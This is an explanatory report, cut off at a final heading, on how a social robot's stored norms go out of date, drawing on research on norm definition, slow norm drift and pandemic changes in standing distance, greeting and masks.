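# Keeping a robot's social norms up to date as the community changes

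## What a robot's norm set contains and how it goes out of date

Social robots work among ordinary people, carrying medication to hospital wards, helping in classrooms, and greeting visitors at reception desks. They have to behave acceptably as well as complete their tasks. What is acceptable depends on social norms, which are a group's informal rules about matters such as how close to stand, how to greet a stranger, and when to be quiet. Designers usually identify these rules in advance by asking community members, watching how people behave, or drawing on written material, then store them in the robot as its norm set.

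A community's norms keep changing after the survey is over, but the robot's stored set stays the same until someone or something updates it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011, last revised 2023) gives the example of smoking in public without asking permission, which people once took for granted and now find unacceptable. *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* (Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil, 2017) lists continuous updating as one of four basic properties of the human norm system, and the engineers' association IEEE calls for norm updating in its guidance on ethical design. Whoever updates the set needs to know what a stored norm consists of, because its parts go out of date separately.

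### The five parts of a norm

The psychologist Bertram Malle and his group at Brown University have worked out a definition with robots in mind. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, define a norm as an instruction, in a given community, to perform or not to perform an action in a given context, provided that enough members of the community demand this of each other and in fact do it. Written out, a norm N has five parts:

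N := ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

S is the community, C the context (a library, a patient's room) and A the action. D is a deontic operator ("deontic" means concerning duty and permission), and its subscript f is the force, or how strongly people demand or forbid the action. On Malle and colleagues' scale, force runs from −1 for the strictest prohibition through 0 for plain permission to +1 for the strictest prescription. P is the prevalence, or the extent to which the community actually obeys the norm.

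A norm differs from a shared taste in that people demand it of each other. Queuing for coffee is a norm, whereas putting milk in it is only a widespread preference, because people don't require it of each other. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil typically count a majority as "enough" people for a norm, but allow the threshold to vary with the norm and the community.

Everyday language already grades the force of a norm. *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* (Malle) reports four studies in which people agreed on the order of such expressions. For prohibitions, "frowned upon" is weaker than "unacceptable", which is weaker than "forbidden". For prescriptions, "called for" is weaker than "expected", which is weaker than "required". The studies yielded five usable grades on each side, so a survey can ask in everyday words and store the answer as a number. That number needs to be stored with its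 scale. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) puts the same quantity on a scale from 0 (prohibited) to 1 (prescribed), with 0.5 meaning "optional". Without the scale, 0.5 could mean either that nobody cares whether something is done or that people quite firmly insist on it.

The 2019 paper explains why demand and prevalence should be kept separate, even though people mostly do what others strongly demand. When a community's norms change, demand sometimes stays strong after prevalence has begun to fall. Some weakly demanded behaviour is also very common simply because it benefits the people who do it.

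### How the robot stores and uses its norms

For storage, Malle and colleagues propose a cube with contexts along one edge, actions along the second and deontic forces along the third. Each cell ties one action to one context with one force:

N_k = C_i ↦ D_f(A_j)

The paper calls the whole cube a norm base and uses "norm set" for the slice that belongs to a single context. For discussing maintenance, it is handier to use "norm set" for all the norms stored in the robot. When the robot recognises a context, it activates the corresponding slice and treats any action without a cell there as irrelevant. It then looks for the way to reach its goal with the smallest penalty for broken norms, where stronger norms carry larger penalties. The robot gets no reward for compliance, because it could otherwise accumulate rewards for the countless forbidden things it is not doing. Efficiency is also treated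 as a norm. In the paper's example, "be efficient" has a force of 0.3, a mild prescription that has to be weighed against politeness.

The cube stores the context, action and force of each norm but omits the definition's other two parts, community and prevalence. Omitting the community does no harm while the robot stays in one place. Omitting prevalence makes the set harder to keep current, because the robot cannot record that people have stopped following a rule they still profess. An entry that can be kept up to date also needs the prevalence, the survey date and a record of who was surveyed.

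The norm set passes through three stages in this scheme. Surveys of the community yield a starting norm base. Community members then turn it into a refined norm base in a safe setting, through a training game in which they correct the actions the system proposes. Finally, the robot takes a deployed norm base into the real setting, where updating and evaluation are meant to continue. Malle and colleagues never intended the starting base to be complete. For a nurse's assistant, they would add training materials, hospital manuals and interviews with the people affected. They describe the steps before deployment in some detail but say much less about what happens to the set afterwards. In 2020, they had not yet tested the whole scheme.

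### A reception robot in a clinic

In an invented example, a clinic puts a robot at its reception desk. In the spring of 2019, its staff survey patients and employees, observe the entrance and waiting room for some weeks, and store four entries in the robot's norm set. Endorsement is the share of people surveyed who say a rule holds in a given context. Prevalence is the share of people observed who followed the rule when the occasion arose.

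| Context | Action | Deontic force (−1 to +1) | Endorsement, 2019 | Prevalence, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor arrives at the desk | Offer a handshake | +0.4 | 80% | 65% |
| Conversation at the desk | Keep about one metre away | +0.6 | 90% | 85% |
| Visitor with a cough in the waiting room | Wear a mask (the robot offers one) | +0.2 | 55% | 10% |
| Waiting room, others present | Make phone calls (the robot asks callers to step outside) | −0.5 | 75% | 60% |

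For the phone calls, the 60% is the share of people who refrained. The robot greets, stands and intervenes according to these rows, and nobody has changed them since.

### Eliciting the starting entries

Malle and colleagues built two tasks for collecting norms from people. In the generation task, they showed 80 people, recruited through the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk, pictures of everyday scenes. There were eight scenes, including a library, a beach, a boardroom and a restaurant. Each person saw four and had up to 60 seconds per picture to type either what one is "supposed to do here" or what one is "not allowed to do here". Two assistants then grouped differently worded answers, such as "read" and "read a book", under common headings. People produced between 3.7 and 7.4 norms per scene on average, and about 1.5 fewer when asked about prohibitions.

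Participants in this task agreed strongly only on the most common norms. On average, 77% of them named the top prescription for a scene, but a fifth or fewer named the tenth. The norms were nonetheless strongly tied to their scenes, prescriptions more so than prohibitions. Of the 80 leading prescriptions (ten for each scene), 70 (87.5%) appeared in only one scene, compared with 37 (46%) of the 80 leading prohibitions.

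The detection task tests recognition instead of recall. A hundred people saw a scene with 14 actions, one after another, and pressed a key to say whether each action was prescribed there (or, in another group, prohibited). Half the actions were "local", meaning the typists had named them most often for that scene, and half were "foreign", taken from other scenes. More than nine in ten people accepted the local prescriptions, and about half accepted the foreign ones. For prohibitions the gap was much narrower, with all local and foreign acceptance rates between 70% and 82%.

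*Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (Malle, Austerweil and colleagues, 2021) is a fuller report. It analysed 119 people in the generation task and recruited 360 for the detection task, of whom 350 finished. Participants endorsed 95% of local prescriptions and 51% of foreign ones; for prohibitions the rates were 83% and 68%. The share of norms unique to one scene was again 87.5% for prescriptions and 48.8% for prohibitions. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the generation study appears to be largely the earlier one with a group on permissions added. Better support comes from a replication summarised in the same report, which used reworded questions and 120 people per type of norm and found the same gap between prescriptions and prohibitions. The evidence is still narrow, since it comes from eight clearly different scenes and a sample of American-style online workers,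 and Malle, Austerweil and colleagues doubt how far the results carry over to more scenes.

An endorsement rate in an old norm set means little unless the reader knows which task produced it. The ten leading prescriptions of a scene averaged 37% when people had to think of them unprompted, while the top seven or so reached 95% when people only had to say yes or no. The reader also needs the background rate. If half the respondents accept a prescription borrowed from some other scene, then 55% for a stored entry (the clinic's mask row) is close to no evidence of a norm. Prohibitions start out less certain than prescriptions, so later changes in them will be harder to detect.

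Malle and colleagues define a norm's prevalence by what people do, but they use the share of people who say the norm applies as an index of it. These two measures may well be similar in a settled community, but they may not be in a changing one, so the clinic's table has a column for each. The 2019 paper is more careful on this point. In its approach, the designer supplies a starting value for prevalence and later corrects it by watching people as well as asking them.

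### What people do, and what they think others want

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri uses expectations to explain why what people say can differ from what they do. According to *The Rules We Live By* (Bicchieri, 2006), a social norm exists when enough people know of a rule for a type of situation and prefer to follow it, but only if they hold two beliefs. The first is an empirical expectation, the belief that enough others follow the rule. The second is a normative expectation, the belief that enough others think one ought to follow it. For some people, the second condition includes the prospect of a sanction, a reaction that marks behaviour as wrong, which can be anything from gossip to ostracism.

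Both expectations are beliefs about other people, and a whole community can hold false ones. The result is pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately reject a norm but follow it because they think others support it. Bicchieri's example is the veil. A woman who dislikes wearing one sees every other woman wearing it, assumes they believe in it, and complies. The next woman then takes her compliance as further evidence of support. Bicchieri and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy both cite a study of landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s. Every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would be.

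When a norm survey asks "What are you supposed to do here?", people tend to report the rule, whatever they privately think of it. The replication in Malle and colleagues' 2021 report supports this, since people asked what they would *want* to do in a scene gave recognisably different answers. A clinic could therefore find that 80% of its patients say you are supposed to shake hands, even though most patients would be glad to see handshakes go. The robot's entry would be correct, because the norm is in force, but the norm would rest on a mistaken belief about what other patients want, which one public refusal might correct. To detect this, the survey would also have to ask patients what they themselves think people ought to do and what they think the others there would say.

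Bicchieri and Malle also disagree about when a norm has ended. On Malle's definition, a rule that hardly anybody follows is no longer a norm. For Bicchieri, it can still be one if enough people would follow it if they believed that others did. If visitors stop shaking hands, the handshake row can eventually be deleted under Malle's definition. Under Bicchieri's, the norm may be dormant, in which case it will return once people see each other shaking hands again. Marking the row inactive and keeping its old values is easy and does not require settling the dispute.

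### Four ways an entry goes out of date

**The force changes.** Suppose that visitors come to care less about handshakes, and the true force slips from +0.4 to +0.25 while the robot's stored value stays the same. With "be efficient" at 0.3, the robot still shakes hands when a queue has formed, whereas under the current norm it would skip the greeting and serve the next person. At quiet hours it would shake hands under either value. If the true force falls below zero, offering a handshake becomes an offence. The size of a change is a poor guide to its consequences. For example, the ban on phone calls could harden from −0.5 to −0.8 without altering anything the robot does, as long as no other norm competes with it.

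**The prevalence changes while the force stays the same.** This is the lingering demand described in the 2019 paper. Suppose the share of people who refrain from taking calls in the waiting room drops from 60% to 30%, but those asked still sincerely say that one shouldn't take them. A robot that works from the force alone keeps sending callers outside and may end up as the only one in the room enforcing the norm. Prevalence can also rise while the force stays the same. For example, the share of coughing visitors who wear masks might rise from 10% to 70% without anyone demanding it. By the coffee test, that would be a new habit, not a stronger norm.

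**The community changes which contexts it distinguishes.** Malle and colleagues in 2019 listed what makes up a context: the place, the time of day, the kind of event, who is present in what role, and the robot's own role. People can start to treat any of these as making a difference. For example, the clinic's visitors might begin to distinguish between talking to someone who has come for a check-up and talking to someone who is visibly ill. "Conversation at the desk" is then two contexts, and one metre is right for only one of them. Repeating the old survey question now gives a misleading answer. If 90% endorse one metre in the first situation and 20% in the second, and respondents are equally likely to have either in mind, the survey shows 55% endorsement, which looks like a norm in decline even though each situation has a fairly clear norm.

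The 2020 paper describes a milder conflict of the same kind in a patient's room. The robot should be quiet there, except when the patient asks a question or when it brings medication and has to announce itself. These instructions contradict each other only if the room counts as a single context.

**A new behaviour has no entry.** If visitors start to greet each other by bumping elbows, the clinic's robot has no row for the action. The cube treats an unlisted action as irrelevant, and a robot penalised only for breaking stored norms gets no penalty for ignoring an offered elbow, so its own records show no fault. The detection task will also miss the gap, since it covers only the actions that someone thought to list. An open question such as "what is one supposed to do here?" can reveal it, which is a good reason to keep using this slower task after the first survey.

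Malle and colleagues name three mistakes that human teachers can correct during training: the robot gets the context wrong or misses a distinction between two variants, its norms for the context are incomplete, or it gives a norm the wrong force. These correspond to three of the four changes. None corresponds to a fall in prevalence, as expected, since the cube does not store prevalence.

### Errors that only look like change

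An entry can be wrong without having gone out of date. Perhaps the clinic's staff mostly asked each other in 2019, and patients never liked handshakes. A complaint in 2026 about the robot's outstretched hand would look the same either way. Drift is the change in a community's norms over time, so detecting it takes two measurements. A new survey that contradicts a stored entry shows only that the entry is wrong now. To tell when it became wrong, the clinic also needs evidence from 2019, such as the original answers with a record of who gave them, the observation notes or old complaints. A bad sample would cast doubt on every entry that came from it, including those nobody has complained about, whereas a real change in the handshake norm would cast doubt first on related norms, such as standing distance.

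A robot may also have an up-to-date norm set and apply the wrong part of it. If it follows a patient from the reception desk into a consulting room and keeps behaving as it would at the desk, people will object, and the fault is in its recognition of the context. A maintainer who mistakes the objections for signs of drift and edits the desk entries will introduce errors into entries that were correct. Moving the robot to a second clinic across town is a different problem, because it will be serving a different community. Patients there may never have shaken hands at reception, and the 2019 survey of the first clinic doesn't show whether their norms have changed.

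## How fast everyday norms change in ordinary years

Few surveys have measured the same everyday norm twice, years apart. Large international surveys regularly ask about abortion and homosexuality, but rarely about everyday behavior such as singing on a bus. Kimmo Eriksson of Mälardalen University in Sweden and his colleagues have made two such comparisons for norms similar to those a robot stores.

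### Twenty years in 22 societies

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, conducted between July 2023 and May 2024. Participants rated how appropriate 15 behaviours are in each of ten situations, such as a funeral, a library or a bus, on a scale from 1 (extremely inappropriate) to 6 (extremely appropriate). This gives 150 norms. Another team had asked about 12 of the behaviours in the same ten situations between 2000 and 2003, so 120 of the norms were measured twice, about twenty years apart. The main comparison covers 22 societies, or 26 with data that arrived after the planned deadline.

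| Behaviour | Change in average rating (six-point scale) | Societies where the rating rose |
|---|---|---|
| Flirt | −0.34 | 18% |
| Argue | −0.31 | 14% |
| Laugh out loud | −0.19 | 41% |
| Kiss | −0.07 | 36% |
| Talk | −0.02 | 45% |
| Sing | 0.00 | 41% |
| Bargain | 0.00 | 41% |
| Curse | +0.09 | 59% |
| Read a newspaper | +0.20 | 91% |
| Eat | +0.28 | 86% |
| Listen to headphones | +0.48 | 95% |
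| Cry | +0.56 | 100% |

These changes are small. The average behaviour's rating moved by about 0.2 points, up or down, and people still find inappropriate what they found inappropriate around 2000. The "more permissive" in the title refers to an overall shift of 0.03 points, which is too small to notice in everyday life.

The survey also asked what someone who disapproved of each behaviour would mainly object to. Behaviours that people called inconsiderate became less acceptable over the two decades. Those they called vulgar did too, but the trend was weaker. Eriksson and colleagues give flirting and cursing as examples of vulgar behaviour that lost acceptance, yet the average rating for cursing rose slightly, so a maintainer should look up the behaviour itself before relying on its category.

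The two studies' questionnaires are more alike than their respondents. Both studies took whoever they could recruit in each society. In the newer one, at least 55% were students and the average age was 27. The analysis adjusts for age and gender, but the two groups may differ in other ways. With only two readings, it is impossible to tell whether a change was gradual or sudden. The second reading came after the pandemic, so the period was not entirely ordinary, and the figures include any lasting effects of those years. The figure for kissing, the listed behaviour with the most bodily contact, fell by only 0.07, but the list does not cover handshakes, standing distance or masks.

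Changes in individual societies can also be larger than the average over all 22. The standard deviation for flirting is 0.32, so a society one standard deviation below the average had a fall of about 0.66 points. Part of the variation between societies will be sampling noise.

The rating scale spans five points and the robot's force scale spans two, so the largest change in the table (crying) converts to a change of roughly 0.22 in a stored entry's force over twenty years, or 0.011 a year. The average change converts to about 0.004 a year. The conversion is only a guide to size, because appropriateness differs from deontic force in that the rating scale doesn't separate what people welcome from what they require. The clinic's handshake entry would have to lose about 0.1 in force before efficiency outweighed it in a queue, which would take more than twenty years at the average pace and about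 nine at the fastest.

### Fifty years in the United States

*Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* (Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova, 2023) compares ratings over a longer period in one country. It repeats a 1974 study in which American college students rated 15 everyday behaviours in 15 situations, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). In January 2023, Eriksson and colleagues asked 555 Americans recruited online to rate 37 behaviours in the same situations. Fourteen behaviours appear in both studies.

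To explain the ratings, the researchers also asked participants to judge, on a five-point scale, how loud, aggressive and space-consuming each behaviour is. Together, these judgements measure the harm each behaviour does to bystanders. Participants then rated how pleasurable it is for the person doing it. Harm and pleasure together account for 63% of the variation in present-day appropriateness across the 37 behaviours.

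Most of the 14 behaviours had become somewhat less appropriate since 1974, with the largest falls for fighting and arguing. Only harm to bystanders predicted change. A behaviour that scored one point worse on the harm index lost an extra 0.58 points on the ten-point scale over the half-century (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.92). The effect of pleasure was −0.01, indistinguishable from zero. Eriksson and his co-authors suggest that people say "don't do that, it's disturbing other people" out loud, whereas "I like doing it" is a private rule of thumb that persuades nobody else.

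Fourteen behaviours are few for a regression, and fighting and arguing, which are extreme in both harm and change, may account for much of the result. The samples also differ, since the 1974 raters were all students. It is somewhat reassuring that in 2023 men and women, younger and older people, graduates and non-graduates, and liberals and conservatives ranked the behaviours almost identically, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. But two groups' ratings can correlate almost perfectly even if one group rates everything half a point lower, so the general decline since 1974 could partly reflect the change of sample. That change is less likely to explain the link between harm and decline.

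The two studies found different overall trends. Norms have become slightly looser across 22 societies since 2000 and somewhat stricter in the United States since 1974. Both studies found that behaviour that bothers other people tends to lose acceptance, but there are exceptions. Crying gained more acceptance internationally than anything else on the list, although the Americans rated it as fairly loud (3.7 out of 5).

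### Changed minds and new generations

A community's norms can shift slowly because its members change their minds, or because members who keep their views for life die and younger people with different views take their place. The second process is called cohort replacement, where a cohort is the people born in the same period. Researchers can tell the two processes apart with a panel, which questions the same people repeatedly, but not with two surveys of different people.

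Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Between 2006 and 2014 it included panels of people whom it interviewed three times, two years apart. Their test relies on the fact that a real change of mind lasts. If people revise their views, the second answer should predict the third better than the first answer does. If people have a fixed view and merely report it a little differently each time, the first two answers should predict the third equally well. As an equation:

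E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

Here y₁, y₂ and y₃ are one person's three answers, α is a constant, and β measures how well the earlier answers predict the last one. The weight φ shows how much more the recent answer counts. It is 0.5 when views are fixed and approaches 1 when changes last.

One example is a question about legal abortion after rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all those changes had been noise, about half of them (129) would have given the new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. The extra 18 people, under 1% of the sample, are the evidence of lasting change.

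About 40% of the 183 questions showed no lasting change at all. For most of the 183, less than 1% of people changed their answers lastingly over two years, and the figure never exceeded 5%. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, reanalysed the same questions with a different statistical model, treating each question in each panel as a separate case. A model of fixed views fitted better in 71% of the 536 cases and a model of lasting change in 16%, with the rest undecided. Because the data are the same, this reanalysis is a check on the method.

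*America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends* (Hout, 2022) compared 283 attitudes, behaviours and identities in the General Social Survey from 1972 to 2018. For 195 of them (69%), the differences between birth cohorts were larger than the changes within cohorts.

*Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) disputes that adults are this settled. It argues that the finding comes from short panels, and that longer ones show people changing after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* partly reconciles the two positions. It found that change within individuals was common but generally small across 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries.

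Kiley and Vaisey's method can also miss a change that a whole community shares. If everyone came to like handshakes less by the same amount, the constant α would absorb the shift and φ would not reflect it. Their questions are also mostly about politics, religion and family, and very few are about manners. Public behaviour, such as going to church or to a bar, showed more lasting change than private opinion did, probably because other people help to keep a new habit going. Everyday norms govern public behaviour, so they may well change faster than opinions do.

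### Why the route matters for a forecast

Cohort replacement can change a community's norms only as fast as its members turn over. Suppose that each year 2% of a clinic's patients die or move away and young adults replace them, and that 80% of those leaving but only 40% of those arriving endorse the handshake. Endorsement among all patients then falls by 0.8 percentage points a year, or about eight points in a decade. A maintainer can predict this decline from a single survey by comparing age groups, if young people keep their views as they grow older. That assumption is least likely to hold for the youngest adults. On several questions, including whether people can be trusted, Kiley and Vaisey found lasting change only among respondents aged 30 or under.

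Opinion can shift faster when people change their minds than when younger cohorts replace older ones, because everyone can change their mind in the same year. They can also change back. In the United States, opinion on gay marriage and on legalising marijuana both shifted a great deal, and the two trends would look alike on a plain chart of support. Panel surveys show that many individuals changed their minds about gay marriage as prominent politicians publicly did the same, while the shift on marijuana came mostly from cohort replacement. A forecaster could have projected the marijuana trend from the age tables, but would have needed to know what politicians were about to say to predict the trend on gay marriage.

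A clinic's patients also come and go faster than a national population. If a student residence opened nearby, the norms among patients could shift as much in one autumn as they would through ten years of generational change. Storing respondents' ages with their survey answers would let the maintainer distinguish such a shift from a change of mind among existing patients.

### Can the direction be predicted?

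The best-developed attempt to predict the direction of change is moral argument theory. Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues (2019) observe that appeals to harm and fairness persuade both liberals and conservatives, while appeals to authority or purity persuade mainly conservatives. They therefore predict that in any long debate, more people will switch towards the position with the better harm and fairness arguments than away from it, and that the position will gain faster the larger its advantage. They tested a mathematical model of this against half a century of American opinion on moral issues and found that positions with such arguments had gained ground. According to Stockholm University, which describes the work as covering 74 issues, change is slower where both sides have powerful arguments, as with euthanasia.

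An experiment supports the assumption about persuasion. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 people moral arguments on nine issues. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' summary, *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, arguments about care and fairness could persuade both liberals and conservatives, while conservative arguments mostly persuaded people who were already conservative. The experiment tested the effect of hearing an argument, but the theory also requires people to argue, and the experiment doesn't show how often they argue about standing distance.

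The twenty-year comparison of everyday norms is a harder test because Eriksson and colleagues registered their predictions before collecting the data. They correctly predicted that norms would loosen overall, though the change was very small, and that inconsiderate behaviour would become less acceptable. They also predicted that vulgar behaviour would become more acceptable as concern with purity declined, but it became less acceptable. They explain this by saying that people now count giving offence as a kind of harm. That may be true, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and a theory that can reclassify offence as harm to fit the results becomes difficult to refute.

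A fourth prediction matters most for a robot because its entries tie an action to a context. Eriksson and colleagues expected behaviour to become less acceptable in situations where it is inconsiderate, such as laughing out loud in a library. The estimate was slightly in the other direction, but it changed sign when they excluded respondents who had failed an attention check. So the theory has had some success in predicting how the acceptability of behaviours changes in general, but none so far in specific contexts.

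Knowing the direction in which a norm is changing doesn't reveal how fast it will change. *A cultural evolution theory for contemporary polarization trends in moral opinions* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2024) discusses the hypothesis that opinion on an issue follows an S-shaped curve, changing slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, with liberals moving earlier than conservatives. If opinion follows such a curve, a decade of little change may precede rapid change, and extending a straight line through two surveys will give a misleading forecast.

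### Tipping points

The panel studies measure private opinions, but a norm that rests on people's expectations about others, as Bicchieri describes, can collapse even if those opinions don't change.

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) produced such collapses in the laboratory. They formed ten online groups of about 20 to 30 people. Participants worked in changing pairs to agree on a name for a pictured face, and earned money when their names matched. Once a group had settled on a name, planted participants began insisting on a different one. They generally won over most of the others if they made up roughly a quarter of the group or more, but failed to change the name if they were fewer.

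The 25% figure has since become popular, but a maintainer should not use it as an alarm level, because the experiment differed from ordinary life. Participants did not care which name won, and using the wrong one lost them a little money but drew no frowns or complaints. The planted minority never wavered, whereas real dissenters do. In the researchers' model, the threshold also shifts with how many past encounters people remember. The same pattern of change is still likely in a clinic, where a minority can grow for a long time with little visible effect before the majority follows quickly. A norm that people hold for its own sake should resist this better than one they follow only because everyone else does.

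### Sorting the clinic robot's entries

For years without a major shock, the evidence supports the following guesses about the four entries from 2019.

| Entry | Sorting | Likely direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep about one metre away at the desk | Likely stable | Slightly stricter, if anything | Standing too close bothers the other person, and 90% already endorse the rule |
| Offer a handshake | Likely stable, but open to a sudden change | Unclear | It is mostly a convention, with no strong harm argument on either side in ordinary years |
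| No phone calls in the waiting room | Likely to drift | Unclear | Calls are loud, but people are getting used to them |
| Mask for a visitor with a cough | Likely to drift | Stronger | A mask protects bystanders, and the norm was weak to begin with |

The theory makes only a weak prediction for the phone entry. In the American study, the average of the three harm ratings for talking on the phone is 2.8 out of 5, close to ordinary talking (2.7) and belching (3.0) and far below fighting (4.5). That suggests at most a slight shift towards strictness. Familiarity may shift the norm towards leniency instead. Across the 150 norms in the international survey, people rated common behaviours as more appropriate, and the rating for headphones rose by almost half a point over the twenty years. There is no trend data for mobile phone use because the survey of 2000 to 2003 did not include it.

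Neither of Eriksson's studies has before-and-after measurements for any of the four behaviours, so each row in this sorting is a weak inference from similar behaviours that do have them. The sorting can help decide which entries to check first, but it doesn't justify leaving any unchecked. The handshake is probably stable, but it still deserves attention because it outweighs efficiency by so little.

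The sorting also assumes that nothing dramatic happens. Vaisey and Kiley concluded that the circumstances that permanently change people's views are rare and seem limited to major public events. The pandemic, one such event, began within a year of the clinic's survey and was directly relevant to three of the four entries.

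## How norms on distance, greeting and masks changed in the pandemic

Within weeks in the spring of 2020, people changed how far apart they stood, how they greeted each other and whether they wore masks. They later reversed some of these changes. A few research groups had measured these behaviors shortly before COVID-19 arrived and could measure them again, which makes the pandemic the best-documented case of a sudden change in everyday norms.

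The studies measured four different things. A preference is the distance at which a person feels comfortable, and behaviour is the distance they actually keep. A legal rule is what a government orders, such as the 1.5 metres that Germany required. A norm, in Malle's sense, exists only if people also demand the distance of each other. Most of the distance studies measured preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about the clinic robot's one-metre entry.

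### Standing distance during the first year

Welsch, Wessels and colleagues (2021), in *Physical distancing and the perception of interpersonal distance in the COVID-19 crisis*, surveyed 136 Germans online ten times between late March and late April 2020. Each time, participants marked a point on a drawing of a human figure to show the distance they currently preferred, the distance they remembered preferring before the pandemic, and the distance they expected to prefer after it. The averages were 183 cm for the current preference, 118 cm for the remembered one and 141 cm for the expected one.

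The distance participants remembered preferring before the pandemic is plausible, since earlier studies had found preferences of 100 to 115 cm. But their memories were not stable, as the remembered distance shrank by several centimetres over the five weeks, and in August it was about 5 cm larger than at the end of April. A maintainer who has no records from before an event can therefore use people's memories to confirm a change of 65 cm, but not one of 10 cm.

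Welsch and colleagues questioned 66 of the participants again in mid-August, when infections in Germany were low. Their preferred distance had fallen by about 17 cm, although the official distance rule was still in force. In October, during the second wave, the 52 remaining participants preferred roughly the same distance as in April. Preferences seem to have followed the infection figures more closely than the rule, but more than half the group had dropped out by then, and two follow-ups cannot establish a cause.

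The participants also stated what distance they considered appropriate during the pandemic. Their answers averaged 172 cm, and none was below 150 cm. As infections declined in April, the distance they considered appropriate shrank slightly, while the distance they preferred for themselves grew by about 8 cm.

Holt, Zapetis and colleagues (2022) took all the measurements for *Personal space increases during the COVID-19 pandemic* in person, in Boston. A staff member walked slowly towards each participant, who said "okay" at the distance they would usually keep from someone they had just met. The researchers compared separate groups of students: 178 from 2017 to 2019, 38 from January and February 2020, and 33 from after March 2020. The first two groups did not differ, but the third kept significantly more space, so personal space was probably not already growing before the pandemic.

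Holt and colleagues also tested 12 adults twice, about ten months apart. The distance at which they stopped an approaching person rose from 78.8 to 124.5 cm. When they walked toward the other person themselves, the distance rose from 62.0 to 99.0 cm. They also kept more distance from computer-generated figures in a virtual-reality headset (125.1 cm, up from 93.1), which cannot infect anyone, so the change had become at least partly automatic. The increase correlated with how likely people thought they were to catch the virus, not with the actual case rate in their town. Twelve people is a very small sample, and seven others from the first session did not return. If the most worried people stayed at home, the true increase was larger.

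### Whether the extra distance lasted

Givon-Benjio, Sokolover and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of interpersonal distance and social distancing before and during COVID-19 pandemic*, found no such increase in Israel. Participants, believing they were about to be interviewed, fetched a chair and placed it opposite the interviewer's. The 87 people tested between December 2018 and February 2020 left 217.6 cm on average, and the 89 tested between December 2020 and June 2022 left 222.0 cm, which is not a significant difference. The study could easily have missed a change of a few centimetres, but the published averages and spreads put the upper limit of a plausible increase at about 15 cm, so a rise like the one in Boston is very unlikely.

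Both results can be right. Most of the second Israeli group took part in 2022, and the economy was fully open on nine in ten testing days. The seated interview also started at a distance of over two metres, which already met the usual pandemic advice, so participants had little reason to move further back.

The Israeli study measured perceived distance separately. After placing the chair, participants went into the hallway and tried to reproduce the distance with two other chairs. Before the pandemic they made it 9 cm too short on average, and afterwards 4 cm too long. People had come to believe they were sitting further apart, although the actual distance had not changed. Survey answers to "How far away do you stand?" could therefore suggest a change in behaviour that had not happened. A third group, tested from November 2022 to March 2023, stopped videos of an approaching stranger instead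 of placing chairs, so its distances cannot be compared directly with those of the first two groups. Within that group, people who were more anxious about COVID-19 preferred more distance (a correlation of 0.42).

The clearest evidence of a return comes from Taiwan. In *Perceived interpersonal distance changes in young Taiwanese pre and post SARS-CoV-2 pandemic*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked 100 young people to move a figure on a screen towards another until they were about to feel uncomfortable. This was in May and June 2022, at the peak of infections. They repeated the test with 100 people in April and May 2023, just after the government had ended compulsory masks. About a third took part both times. The average distance fell from 170.3 to 81.0 cm. In 2022 participants stayed about 50 cm farther from an unmasked figure than from a masked one, and a year later the difference was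 about 20 cm.

Despite its title, the Taiwanese study has no measurements from before the pandemic. Chen and colleagues compare their result with an earlier international survey, which put the distance to strangers in Southeast Asia at about 110 cm. They conclude that people no longer kept the extra distance and perhaps stood even closer than before the pandemic. The methods differ too much to support the second claim. The fall in distance by 2023 is convincing, especially because both groups first watched a video on how the virus spreads, which should have encouraged caution in 2023 as well. It also goes against the German participants' prediction that they would keep some of the extra distance, though these were different people in a different country.

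One study found a similar pattern with people's belongings. Guo, Ikeda and colleagues (2025), in *Social distancing between personal belongings during the COVID-19 pandemic*, asked 68 students in Japan to put their things on a table where another person had just left a bag. Between June 2022 and January 2023, the students left an average gap of 43.6 cm, compared with 20.6 cm in an experiment published in 2016 that used the same procedure. The pandemic may not explain the whole difference, because the experiments were six or more years apart and different people left the first bag.

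| Study | Method | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welsch and colleagues, Germany | Mark on a drawing | 118 cm, recalled | 183 cm, current preference | 141 cm, predicted |
| Holt and colleagues, Boston (12 people) | Stopping an approaching person | 78.8 cm, measured | 124.5 cm, measured | None |
| Givon-Benjio and colleagues, Israel | Placing a chair | 217.6 cm, measured | 222.0 cm, measured | Different task |
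| Chen and colleagues, Taiwan | Moving a figure on a screen | None | 170.3 cm, current preference | 81.0 cm, current preference |
| Guo and colleagues, Japan | Placing belongings | 20.6 cm, measured | 43.6 cm, measured | None |

The distances between people in the "before" column alone range from 79 to 218 cm. The method and situation affect the figure more than the events of 2020 did, so a clinic should compare its 2019 figure only with a new one obtained in the same way. The latest readings in the table are the Taiwanese ones from spring 2023, and we found no measurements of standing distance made between 2024 and 2026.

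### Which norms the first months changed

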